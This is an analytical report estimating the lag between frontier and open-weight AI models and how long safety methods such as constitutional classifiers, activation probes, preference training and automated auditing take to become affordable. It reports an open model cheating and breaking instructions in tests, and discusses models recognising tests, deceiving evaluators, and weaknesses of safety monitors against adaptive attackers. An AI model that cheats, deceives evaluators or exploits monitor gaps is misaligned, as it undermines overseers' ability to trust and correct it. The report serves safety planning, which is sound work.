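In Mozilla's fit, the frontier time horizon doubles every 5.5 months (D) and is 1.74 times that of the best open models (R), so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so on these trend lines the best open model of the same date would manage tasks of about 7 hours. The lag in this fit also shrinks over time, because the open models' horizon doubles faster, every 3.9 months.

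Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the data may include few recent open models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it sometimes skips releases. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?*, the 2026 comparison of public and private benchmarks, wrote that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. That model, Kimi K2, had a horizon of 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. Kimi K2 was therefore about 9 months behind, twice Mozilla's figure.

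Lyptus Research has measured time horizons on 291 cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models lag by about 5.7 months and that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models can therefore manage tasks about half as long as frontier models can.

The computing budget for each attempt can matter more than the lag. GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With ten million tokens, it rose to 10.5 hours. At the usual doubling time, the frontier would need about 10 months to make the same gain. If open models benefit as much from a larger budget, an attacker willing to pay for it could cancel out the whole lag. They may not benefit as much, since GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's range tests with a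 limit of 100 million tokens.

### Biology

No one seems to have published a figure for the lag in biological capabilities. AISI says its cyber results do not support inferences about other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it scored how readily and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct. A model could therefore get an alarming score by confidently giving long instructions that don't work.

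The closest evidence on knowledge comes from GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 and 4 points below GPT-5.5, so open models may have nearly caught up in textbook science. However, the scores are so close to 100% that the test no longer separates strong models well. It also doesn't test whether a model can guide an untrained person through laboratory work, which is mainly what biological safeguards are meant to prevent. Until someone measures that directly, planners have to use a lag measured in another subject, and it would be safer to use one of the shorter ones.

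### Capabilities that matter for misalignment

The hazard thresholds for alignment methods concern different abilities, such as deceiving evaluators, recognising a test and automating AI research. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the lag for the first two.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 cheated and broke instructions in Irregular's tests. This finding doesn't show how far open models lag, because it doesn't establish when a closed model first behaved as badly. Such behaviour may not have a meaningful lag anyway, because developers can increase or reduce it through training. A more capable model may therefore cheat less than its predecessor.

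A model's ability to deceive an evaluator is different from its tendency to do so, and should grow with general capability. Researchers could measure the lag in this ability by instructing successive closed and open models to deceive on the same task and comparing the dates of the first successes. They could measure the lag in the ability to tell a test from real use in the same way. Both measurements would be useful to the developer of a follower model, because once the model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in safety checks is much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

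Better substitute measures exist for the automation of AI research, though they still don't give the lag in months. One is PortBench, a test that CAISI keeps private. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which put it more than 4 months behind on that test. Epoch AI came closer to real research by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including data analysis and designing experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Both results suggest that the lag in research automation is longer than the general lag, but testing a few models on one date can't show how much longer.

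### Dating a hazard threshold

When no benchmark directly measures a dangerous capability, a frontier developer's decisions can help date when models crossed the threshold. The lag starts on the day a developer first restricted a model, or switched on a safeguard, because of that capability. It ends on the day people could download the weights of the first open-weight model to match the developer's model on the closest available test.

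Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, so it gave access only to trusted defenders. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, published on Anthropic's website, that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, whose weights had been available for about a month. The lag between the April announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August was 4 to 5 months.

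Anthropic competes with Z.AI and favours caution about releasing such models, so it helps that others have tested GLM-5.3 too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. This supports the claim that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, but not the claim that it equals Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, which is nearly as much as the 6 points the closed frontier gained in the six months after Mythos Preview.

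The lag therefore depends on which level of capability in this range counts as dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous once it can build any complete exploit, GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold in August. If the threshold is Mythos Preview's full level, no open-weight model on the index had reached it by late October, and the lag was already at least 6 months. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend when it appeared, but an open model came close to matching it within 5 months, so a large jump at the frontier does not guarantee a long lag.

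The method measures the lag much less precisely for biology. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. No public series of biological tests covers both Opus 4 and the open models that followed, so they can only be compared on general capability. Opus 4 scored below 148 on the ECI. The first closed model to reach 148 did so on 10 June 2025, and the first open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, did so on 27 January 2026. An open model therefore matched Opus 4's general capability within 250 days, or about 8 months, and perhaps much sooner. Open models could have matched its biological capability earlier or later than that.

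The date of a safeguard can also differ from the date of the hazard. Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before it knew whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. If models crossed it only later, the safeguards came before the hazard. Safeguards may instead come after the hazard if a developer notices a capability only after release.

In the cyber case, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from its first day. Z.AI would have needed a substitute for that restriction that worked inside the weights and was ready before it finished training GLM-5.3. If such a method had first worked at the frontier in April, Z.AI would have had less than the 4 to 5 months between the two releases to adapt it.

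## Forecasting whether the lag will last

The lag of 4 to 5 months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 applies to mid-2026. A safety project that starts now will probably deliver its method in 2027, when the lag could be longer or shorter.

### Chip controls

Developers with less computing power tend to fall further behind, so chip controls should lengthen the lag for the Chinese companies that make most of the best open-weight models. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*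 (2026). The limit is 12 million units on the US government's scale of chip performance, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, which is too few to train a flagship model quickly. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from its planned November release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. DeepSeek has already begun to cap daily use and cut off long conversations for people who don't pay. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) attributes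 these limits to a shortage of computing power.

Longer intervals between releases lengthen the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. Suppose a follower releases a model every 6 months, and each one matches a closed model from 3 months earlier. The lag is 3 months for a threshold that the new model barely reaches and 9 months for one that the previous model barely missed, with an average of 6. With a year between releases, the lag ranges from 3 to 15 months and averages 9. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives 9 months as the upper figure in a forecast for Chinese models. In practice, smaller updates fill some of the time between major releases.

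Followers outside China also limit how far the lag can grow. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the best open-weight model on 3 December would still have been less than 6 months behind on Raschka's index, thanks to Amazon Ergo, and chip controls on China don't affect Amazon.

Chinese companies can also get around the controls. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. But they also cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, so fewer restricted chips may now be reaching China.

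Earlier controls had less effect on the lag than many people expected. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), calls it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. The new rule is stricter, but models due in early 2027 may already be well into training. If the rule lengthens the lag, it will probably add a few months, mostly later in 2027.

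### Distillation and other ways of copying

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. It shortens the lag because the follower gets some of the results of the frontier developer's research without repeating the work. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also said Moonshot had switched between access methods to avoid detection, and that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Kimi K3 launched about five weeks after Fable became public, so if the accusation is right, distillation can be very quick. The practice isn't confined to one company. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review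 of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to stop distillation, and their efforts seem to have had some effect. One of The Business Times' sources said better safeguards against it were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. This comes from a single anonymous source, and Z.AI was also short of computing power, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

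Lambert doubts that restrictions on distillation will decide whether open models keep up. An earlier essay, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), describes another cheap way to do so. Developers now train models largely on practice tasks that a computer can score. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for these tasks, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Blocking distillation would not stop those purchases. But Lambert expects open models to struggle as frontier developers move into law, accounting and healthcare, where the training data is more private.

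Published research and staff who change employers also shorten the lag, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new approach and the others work out how it was done. Companies try to slow this with secrecy. When METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its lead depends on ideas as well as chips.

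### Companies that stop publishing weights

A follower can also lengthen the open-weight lag by keeping its model private. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and said it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If that is right, a closed fast follower is now almost level with the frontier, though people still have to wait for a comparable model they can download.

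Financial pressure may push other companies the same way. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026, and their models to show the effect 3 to 9 months later. A developer short of funds has a good reason to sell access to its best model instead of giving it away. However, a lag that comes from withheld weights may not last, because the company can publish them at any time. The lag would then shrink without anyone having trained a new model.

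### How AI-assisted research changes a month of lag

AI now does some of the work of building better AI, which may make the frontier move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

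METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The lower figure is probably better for planning because several companies take turns in the lead.

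By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. The two findings are compatible, since they concern different companies, and automating parts of a process needn't speed up the whole. But by late November, the head of Google DeepMind said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview about new products is weaker evidence than a safety report, so the disagreement is unresolved.

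If the frontier does speed up, the same lag covers a larger difference in capability:

capability gap = frontier's pace × lag.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the frontier gained roughly 1 ECI point a month, so a 4-month lag meant a gap of about 4 points. At twice that pace, the same lag would mean a gap of about 8 points. The gap can also be measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months at the frontier, a 4-month lead lets frontier models complete tasks 1.7 times as long as followers' models can. If it doubles in half that time, they can complete tasks 2.7 times as long.

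A faster frontier also shortens the head start in the timing rule. Suppose a safety method starts to work once models are within 3 points of the hazard threshold. If the frontier advances 1 point a month, the method is ready 3 months before the frontier crosses the threshold. With a 4-month lag, that leaves 7 months to adapt it for followers. At 2 points a month with the same lag, the head start falls to 1.5 months and the total to 5.5 months. Safety researchers can use AI too, though, and may get more done in each month.

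The measured lag is slow to show that followers are falling behind. Suppose the frontier doubles its pace from 1 point a month to 2, while a follower that was 4 months behind continues at 1:

| Months since the frontier sped up | Gap in points | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 | 8 | 4 months |
| 6 | 10 | 5 months |
| 12 | 16 | 8 months |

For the first 4 months the lag doesn't change, because the follower is still reaching levels that the frontier reached at its old pace. The gap in points grows immediately, so it gives an earlier warning.

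METR dates the speed-up from October 2025. If followers had continued at their old pace, the lag should have grown to well over 6 months by December 2026, even with the lower figure of 1.4, but the best open-weight model was 3 months behind. Followers seem to have sped up as well, at least on public benchmarks, perhaps because they also use AI in their research or because distillation passes on the frontier's gains.

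### Unreleased models and negotiated waits

Frontier developers have their models for some time before release, as with GPT-4 and Fable, so their true lead is longer than the published lag. If closed developers hold their models back longer, the published lag can shrink while their true lead stays the same. Followers also can't distil a model until they have access to it.

Limited releases make the starting date harder to choose. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported at the end of September that Google's model had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its index, but only selected users had access to Google's model at the time.

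Outsiders may learn about a dangerous capability months after it appears. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost 4 months later. If outside safety researchers had waited for that judgement before starting work, they would have used up nearly all of a 4-month lag.

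An agreement to slow the frontier could shorten the lag. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If followers outside the agreement did not slow down, a 90-day wait could cut a 4-month lag to 1 month.

If the frontier crosses a threshold 3 months later than it would have, the lag is 3 months shorter, but that does not necessarily leave less time to adapt safety methods. If a method already works, the time between when it first worked and when the follower crosses the threshold is the same, because neither date has changed. There is less time if researchers can only develop the method on a model that has crossed the threshold, because they start 3 months later and the follower still crosses on the same date. A wait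 might also slow followers that depend on distillation, since they would have no stronger model to copy.

### Capability gains after release

An open-weight model may become dangerous after its release because people can train the weights further, connect the model to better tools or give it more computing power for each task. On Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.1 points below the leading closed reasoning model. DeepSeek closed that gap with an update about four months later. Anyone with the skill and computing power could have attempted similar training on the weights DeepSeek had already published.

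People sometimes find new uses for unchanged weights, so the date when they first demonstrate a capability can put the crossing date too late. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built Firefox exploits from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The weights had come out about two months earlier, and the model could presumably have done this from the start.

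Safeguards inside the weights must be ready by the release of the first model that could later be made dangerous. Suppose further training and better tools can add 2 points to a released model, and followers gain 1 point a month. The first follower model that could later be pushed over the danger threshold then comes out 2 months before the first that exceeds it at release, so the safeguards must be ready 2 months sooner. Closed models also improve after release, but their developers can add a safeguard when they notice.

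### How the forecasts have done

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in the lag to zero and projected, partly as a joke, that open models would catch up on 3 December. It then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under 5 months. Much of the narrowing came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to 1 or 2, but on most of the other tests the lag had grown.

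The straight-line forecast was off by 3 months, and a forecast of no change from the 18-benchmark average would have been off by about 2 months. The comparison is rough because Raschka's measurement used a different index. But the straight line was clearly flawed anyway, since it would also have put open models ahead of the frontier by January.

Other trends lead to similar predictions. If both trends in Mozilla's fit of task lengths continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months. Cloutier and colleagues' halving trend never reaches zero, but one more halving would bring the catch-up time down to 2.5 or 3 months. Both calculations leave out the next jump at the frontier, and any trend fitted while followers are catching up will predict that they will soon succeed. Cloutier and colleagues say that the lead reopens whenever a closed developer finds a new approach, and Mozilla finds that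 the gap resets with each release cycle.

### Ranges to plan on

These ranges for 2027 are judgements based on the measurements and calculations so far. They count from the public release of the frontier model.

| Situation | Lag to plan on |
|---|---|
| Short, well-defined tasks, such as building an exploit for a known flaw | 3 to 5 months |
| Long tasks that a model must complete alone, or problems unlike its training | 6 to 10 months |
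| The United States refuses most chip licences, and few developers outside China publish strong models | 9 to 12 months |
| Frontier developers observe a 60-to-90-day wait and followers do not | 0 to 3 months for short tasks |

People with access to unreleased models can add to the lag the time between training and release, which was nearly 4 months for Fable. For a safeguard that has to be in the weights before an irreversible release, 4 months is a sensible single estimate of the lag. For a closed fast follower, 6 months is reasonable because it can install a method late.

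The first sign to watch is what happens to Chinese companies' overseas computing power after the licence deadline of 17 February. If Z.AI releases GLM-5.5 in the first quarter and it matches a closed model less than 5 months old, neither the chip rule nor the measures against distillation will have changed much yet. The open-weight range should go up if Moonshot or Z.AI follows Alibaba and keeps its next flagship private, or if the gap in points widens for several months in a row. It should come down if only the frontier developers agree to wait, or if someone finds a cheap way to make already released open models much more capable.

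## Estimating how long a safety method takes to become affordable

The lag to plan on is about 4 months for open-weight safeguards and 6 months for closed fast followers. The timing rule's other input is the transfer time. Nobody seems to have collected transfer times for many methods, but a few methods have well-documented histories, one of which includes detailed cost figures.

### Five stages, some of them at the same time

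The table divides the transfer into stages and dates them for the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous answers.

| Stage | What to date | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| First success | The first test in which the method works | Before February 2025 |
| Publication | The first public description | 3 February 2025 |
| Cost reduction | The first design at a price followers could pay | January 2026 |
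| Independent reimplementation | The first open version from another team | July 2026 |
| A version for non-specialists | The first ready-made package | July 2026, for screening requests only |

Publication is the easiest stage to put a date on, and first success is the hardest because developers rarely disclose when a method began to work. A transfer time counted from publication is therefore a minimum. Cost reduction has no single date, since a price that suits a large closed follower may be far too high for a university group. The release of downloadable software that works with its default settings is a reasonable marker of when non-specialists can use a method.

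Adding up the stages can overstate the total time. Once a method is public, one team can make it cheaper while another builds its own version. If these jobs take 11 and 8 months respectively, followers wait 11 months when the teams work in parallel and 19 when the second team waits for the first. Developers can also publish before they have a practical system, or release a finished tool on the day they announce it.

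### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheap

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announced the method on 3 February 2025. It uses two language models as classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used other models to generate training examples from it.

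*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to running costs. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for the model alone.

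Sharma and colleagues estimated that 23.7% by using list prices to compare the cost of running the classifiers and the main model on 1,000 real exchanges. These averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Because the inputs were about 32 times as long as the outputs, the overhead is roughly the classifier model's input price divided by the main model's. A follower whose main model costs a quarter as much to run would therefore pay about 95% extra for the same classifiers.

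Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for ways to avoid running a separate model on everything. A language model computes millions of internal numbers, called *activations*, as it reads and writes. A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a score, in this case for how harmful an exchange looks. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that probes detected harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. They also tried a probe as a first stage that passes suspicious requests to a large classifier, so that

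total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. This cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But nobody had yet tried to defeat these particular detectors, so the result was promising rather than ready to use.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined these ideas in a system that Anthropic tried on a month of real traffic. They compared the running costs of four designs:

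| Design | Relative cost | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | Separate classifiers read requests and answers |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | One classifier reads each answer together with its request |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | A small classifier screens everything and passes on about 10% |
| Production | 3.5 | A probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% |

The final design cost about 40 times less than the exchange classifier, which was itself 50% dearer than the previous generation. If the previous generation added 23.7% to running costs, the final overhead is

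23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%.

The calculation assumes that the "previous generation" in 2026 added the same percentage to the main model's cost as the January 2025 system. This is only roughly true, because one of its two classifiers was smaller. The calculation also assumes that list prices and computing costs are interchangeable, and that the main model's cost stayed the same, although the final system protected a newer model. These assumptions don't seem to distort the result much, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

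Most of the saving came from the probe. The two-stage design was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from using a newer and better-engineered large classifier, so screening with a small classifier first contributed a factor of only 1.8. The small classifier still had to process all the traffic, which used about 77% of the two-stage budget. Replacing it with a nearly free probe lowers the relative cost from 27.8 to about 6.4. Passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% lowers it further to 3.5, which matches the measured figure.

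Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, to illustrate how little computation a probe needs. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations, so followers can also use probes to reduce computation.

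Anthropic's cheaper system also seems to protect at least as well as the previous generation. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, though a rate calculated from one discovery is very uncertain.

### What outsiders could run

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), dated 3 July 2026, introduced what its developers call the first open-weight implementation of constitutional classifiers, 17 months after Anthropic's announcement. Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology built versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. They screen requests but not answers, so they reproduce only half of Anthropic's original system. On standard tests, the smaller version wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless requests and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. Those tests contain many borderline cases, so the 4.3%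 isn't comparable with Anthropic's refusal rate on everyday traffic.

Followers had other classifiers before then, such as Meta's Llama Guard from 2023, which screens both requests and answers. But cheap detectors can be much less useful than their scores suggest. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested four open guard models and three detectors that read activations. All of them were better at catching requests the main model would have refused than requests it would have answered. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar problem in 15 models. At the same rate of false alarms, detectors that read a model's activations did no better than watching whether the model refused.

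These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Karne trained two of the activation detectors on 3,000 public examples covering many kinds of harm, whereas Anthropic's early probes had about 70,000 examples, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. Better training data may explain much of the difference. Karne raised one guard model's detection rate on the requests that matter from 24% to 89% by retraining it on better examples. A transfer should be dated by when a cheap version works, and by that standard 17 months may be too short for the classifiers.

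### Google DeepMind's detectors for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design from Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A trained probe handles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. This combination made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash judging every request, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. Checking every request with a model as capable as the main one could double running costs. At one-fiftieth of the cost of those checks, the combination would add about 2% to running costs.

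Google has deployed probes of this kind. Two companies achieved 40-fold and 50-fold savings with the same basic design, which suggests that others could too. However, Kramár and colleagues studied only requests, and they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A follower needs more than Google's published design to use probes like Google's. Each probe interprets the activations of one particular model, so the follower has to train a new probe for its own model, and somebody has to supply the training examples.

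### Fixed costs fall more slowly

The 0.9% figure covers only the cost of each use. A developer also pays fixed costs, such as testing, that don't depend on how many people it serves. For the 2025 prototype, Anthropic had 183 active outside testers, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to defeat it and earned $95,000 in bounties and survey payments. That is about $20 an hour, not counting the cost of the staff who ran the programme and judged the results.

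The final system of 2026 went through another 1,736 hours of testing. Testers made about 1.7 million queries across the four designs in the 2026 comparison. Between the two papers, the cost per use fell by a factor of more than 25, while the testing hours for a single system fell by a factor of less than 3. The comparison is rough because the hours partly reflect how long Anthropic chose to keep testing. Still, no technique reduces the need for skilled testers the way probes reduce the cost per use.

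Fixed costs are hardest to afford for small followers. Suppose two developers each spend $500,000 on data, testing and staff for a classifier that adds 0.9% to running costs. If one spends $100 million a year serving its model, the classifier adds $900,000 to that bill, and the fixed costs equal another 0.5% of it. If the other spends $1 million a year, the classifier adds $9,000, but the fixed costs equal half its annual bill.

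Some fixed costs can be reduced. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe directly on very long inputs, training cost 22 times as much as on short ones. They then found designs that learn from short inputs alone and still handle long ones, with an error score of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long inputs. HaloGuard used language models to generate much of its training set of 1.26 million examples, which would have been very expensive to write by hand. Google still relied on cybersecurity experts to select and label its examples, because requests from attackers and defenders look so alike.

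### Preference training and a simpler procedure

Training a model on human preferences became affordable for a different reason. Researchers found that they could leave out most of the procedure.

In the older version, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose the better of two answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices. The main model then repeatedly generates new answers, and the developers adjust it towards answers with a high predicted reward while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. This requires running several large models at once, and the training is often unstable.

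Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed in May 2023 that the reward model is unnecessary. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the same probability for the starting model. The model that best satisfies the older procedure's goal is related to the reward r by

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

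where β sets how strongly the procedure resists drift. Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The standard model of human choice uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. Developers can therefore train directly on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ by minimising

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]),

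where σ is the logistic function. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The model doesn't have to write any new answers during training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Five months later, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter open model and published their code (*Zephyr*, 2023). Each training run took 2 to 4 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the longest run would cost $192. The resulting model scored higher on a conversation test than Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model, which was trained with the older procedure.

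Standard toolkits included the procedure by May 2024, and *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) reports slightly better scores with the same recipe. In January 2026, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) described a run that took 5 hours on six newer chips. The run used a public software library and settings mostly copied from another open model.

Five months is very fast, but it counts only from when the simplified procedure appeared. OpenAI published InstructGPT, its best-known use of the older procedure, in March 2022, so the full transfer took at least 19 months. Tunstall and colleagues also trained only for helpfulness and left safety to future work. They had GPT-4 rate the answers instead of paying human judges, so their low cost depended on access to a stronger model.

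### Auditing tools released from the start

Anthropic launched Petri, a set of automated alignment tests, as open-source software in October 2025. An auditor model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and another model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Petri works on any language model, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

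Publication, reduced cost and a version for outsiders therefore arrived together. Anthropic had already used earlier auditing agents on Claude 4, released in May 2025, so the transfer took about 5 months from that first known use. Outsiders also adopted the tool quickly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released on 22 January, mentions recent work with it by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic later handed Petri over to an outside organisation, Meridian Labs.

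An auditing tool is easier to share than a classifier because it can run occasionally, on a copy of the model, without slowing down customers' requests. But someone still has to interpret the results and fix the model. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. IT Brief New Zealand describes an addition to the auditing tool Petri that makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and software that surround the model in actual use. A follower that downloaded Petri once and never updated it would miss later improvements like this.

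### Transfer times against the lag

By the timing rule, a method needs a head start equal to its transfer time minus the lag:

| Method | Transfer time | Head start needed with a 4-month lag | With a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, to an open version for requests | 17 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| Preference training, from InstructGPT | 19 months | 15 months | 13 months |
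| Preference training, from the simpler procedure | 5 months | 1 month | None |
| Automated auditing | 5 months | 1 month | None |

Anthropic announced the classifiers three and a half months before it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, so their actual head start was much shorter than 11 months. An open-weight model matched Opus 4's general capability about 8 months after Anthropic applied those safeguards, so the head start and the lag together came to just under 12 months. Anthropic published the cheap design at about the end of that period, but HaloGuard came 5 months too late. If open models matched Opus 4's biological skills before its general capability, HaloGuard was even later.

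The result is better for a closed fast follower, which could have accepted the 23.7% overhead from the beginning or built its own version of the lower-overhead design from early 2026. For an open-weight developer, even a classifier that was ready on time would have protected only the copies it hosted itself.

This may also be why the open version took so long. Open-weight developers had little reason to hurry, so the 17 months reflect low demand as well as technical difficulty. A funded team that started in February 2025 might have finished much sooner.

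### How far these cases generalise

All these methods became cheaper, which is partly why their histories are easy to find. The only record of a method that stayed expensive may be its original paper. Suppose that four of ten methods become affordable after 12 months and the other six are still too expensive after three years. The average for completed transfers is 12 months, even though most of the methods take more than three years. A fair estimate would include the failures as minimum values, as with unfinished lags, but nobody seems to have a list of them.

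Anthropic and Google cut costs by no longer using a second model to repeat work that the first had already done, and direct preference optimisation did so by removing a model altogether. Similar savings are plausible for other methods whose cost is mostly duplicated computation. These cases give much less reason to expect savings when the cost is mostly experts' time, as in testing a defence or labelling difficult examples.

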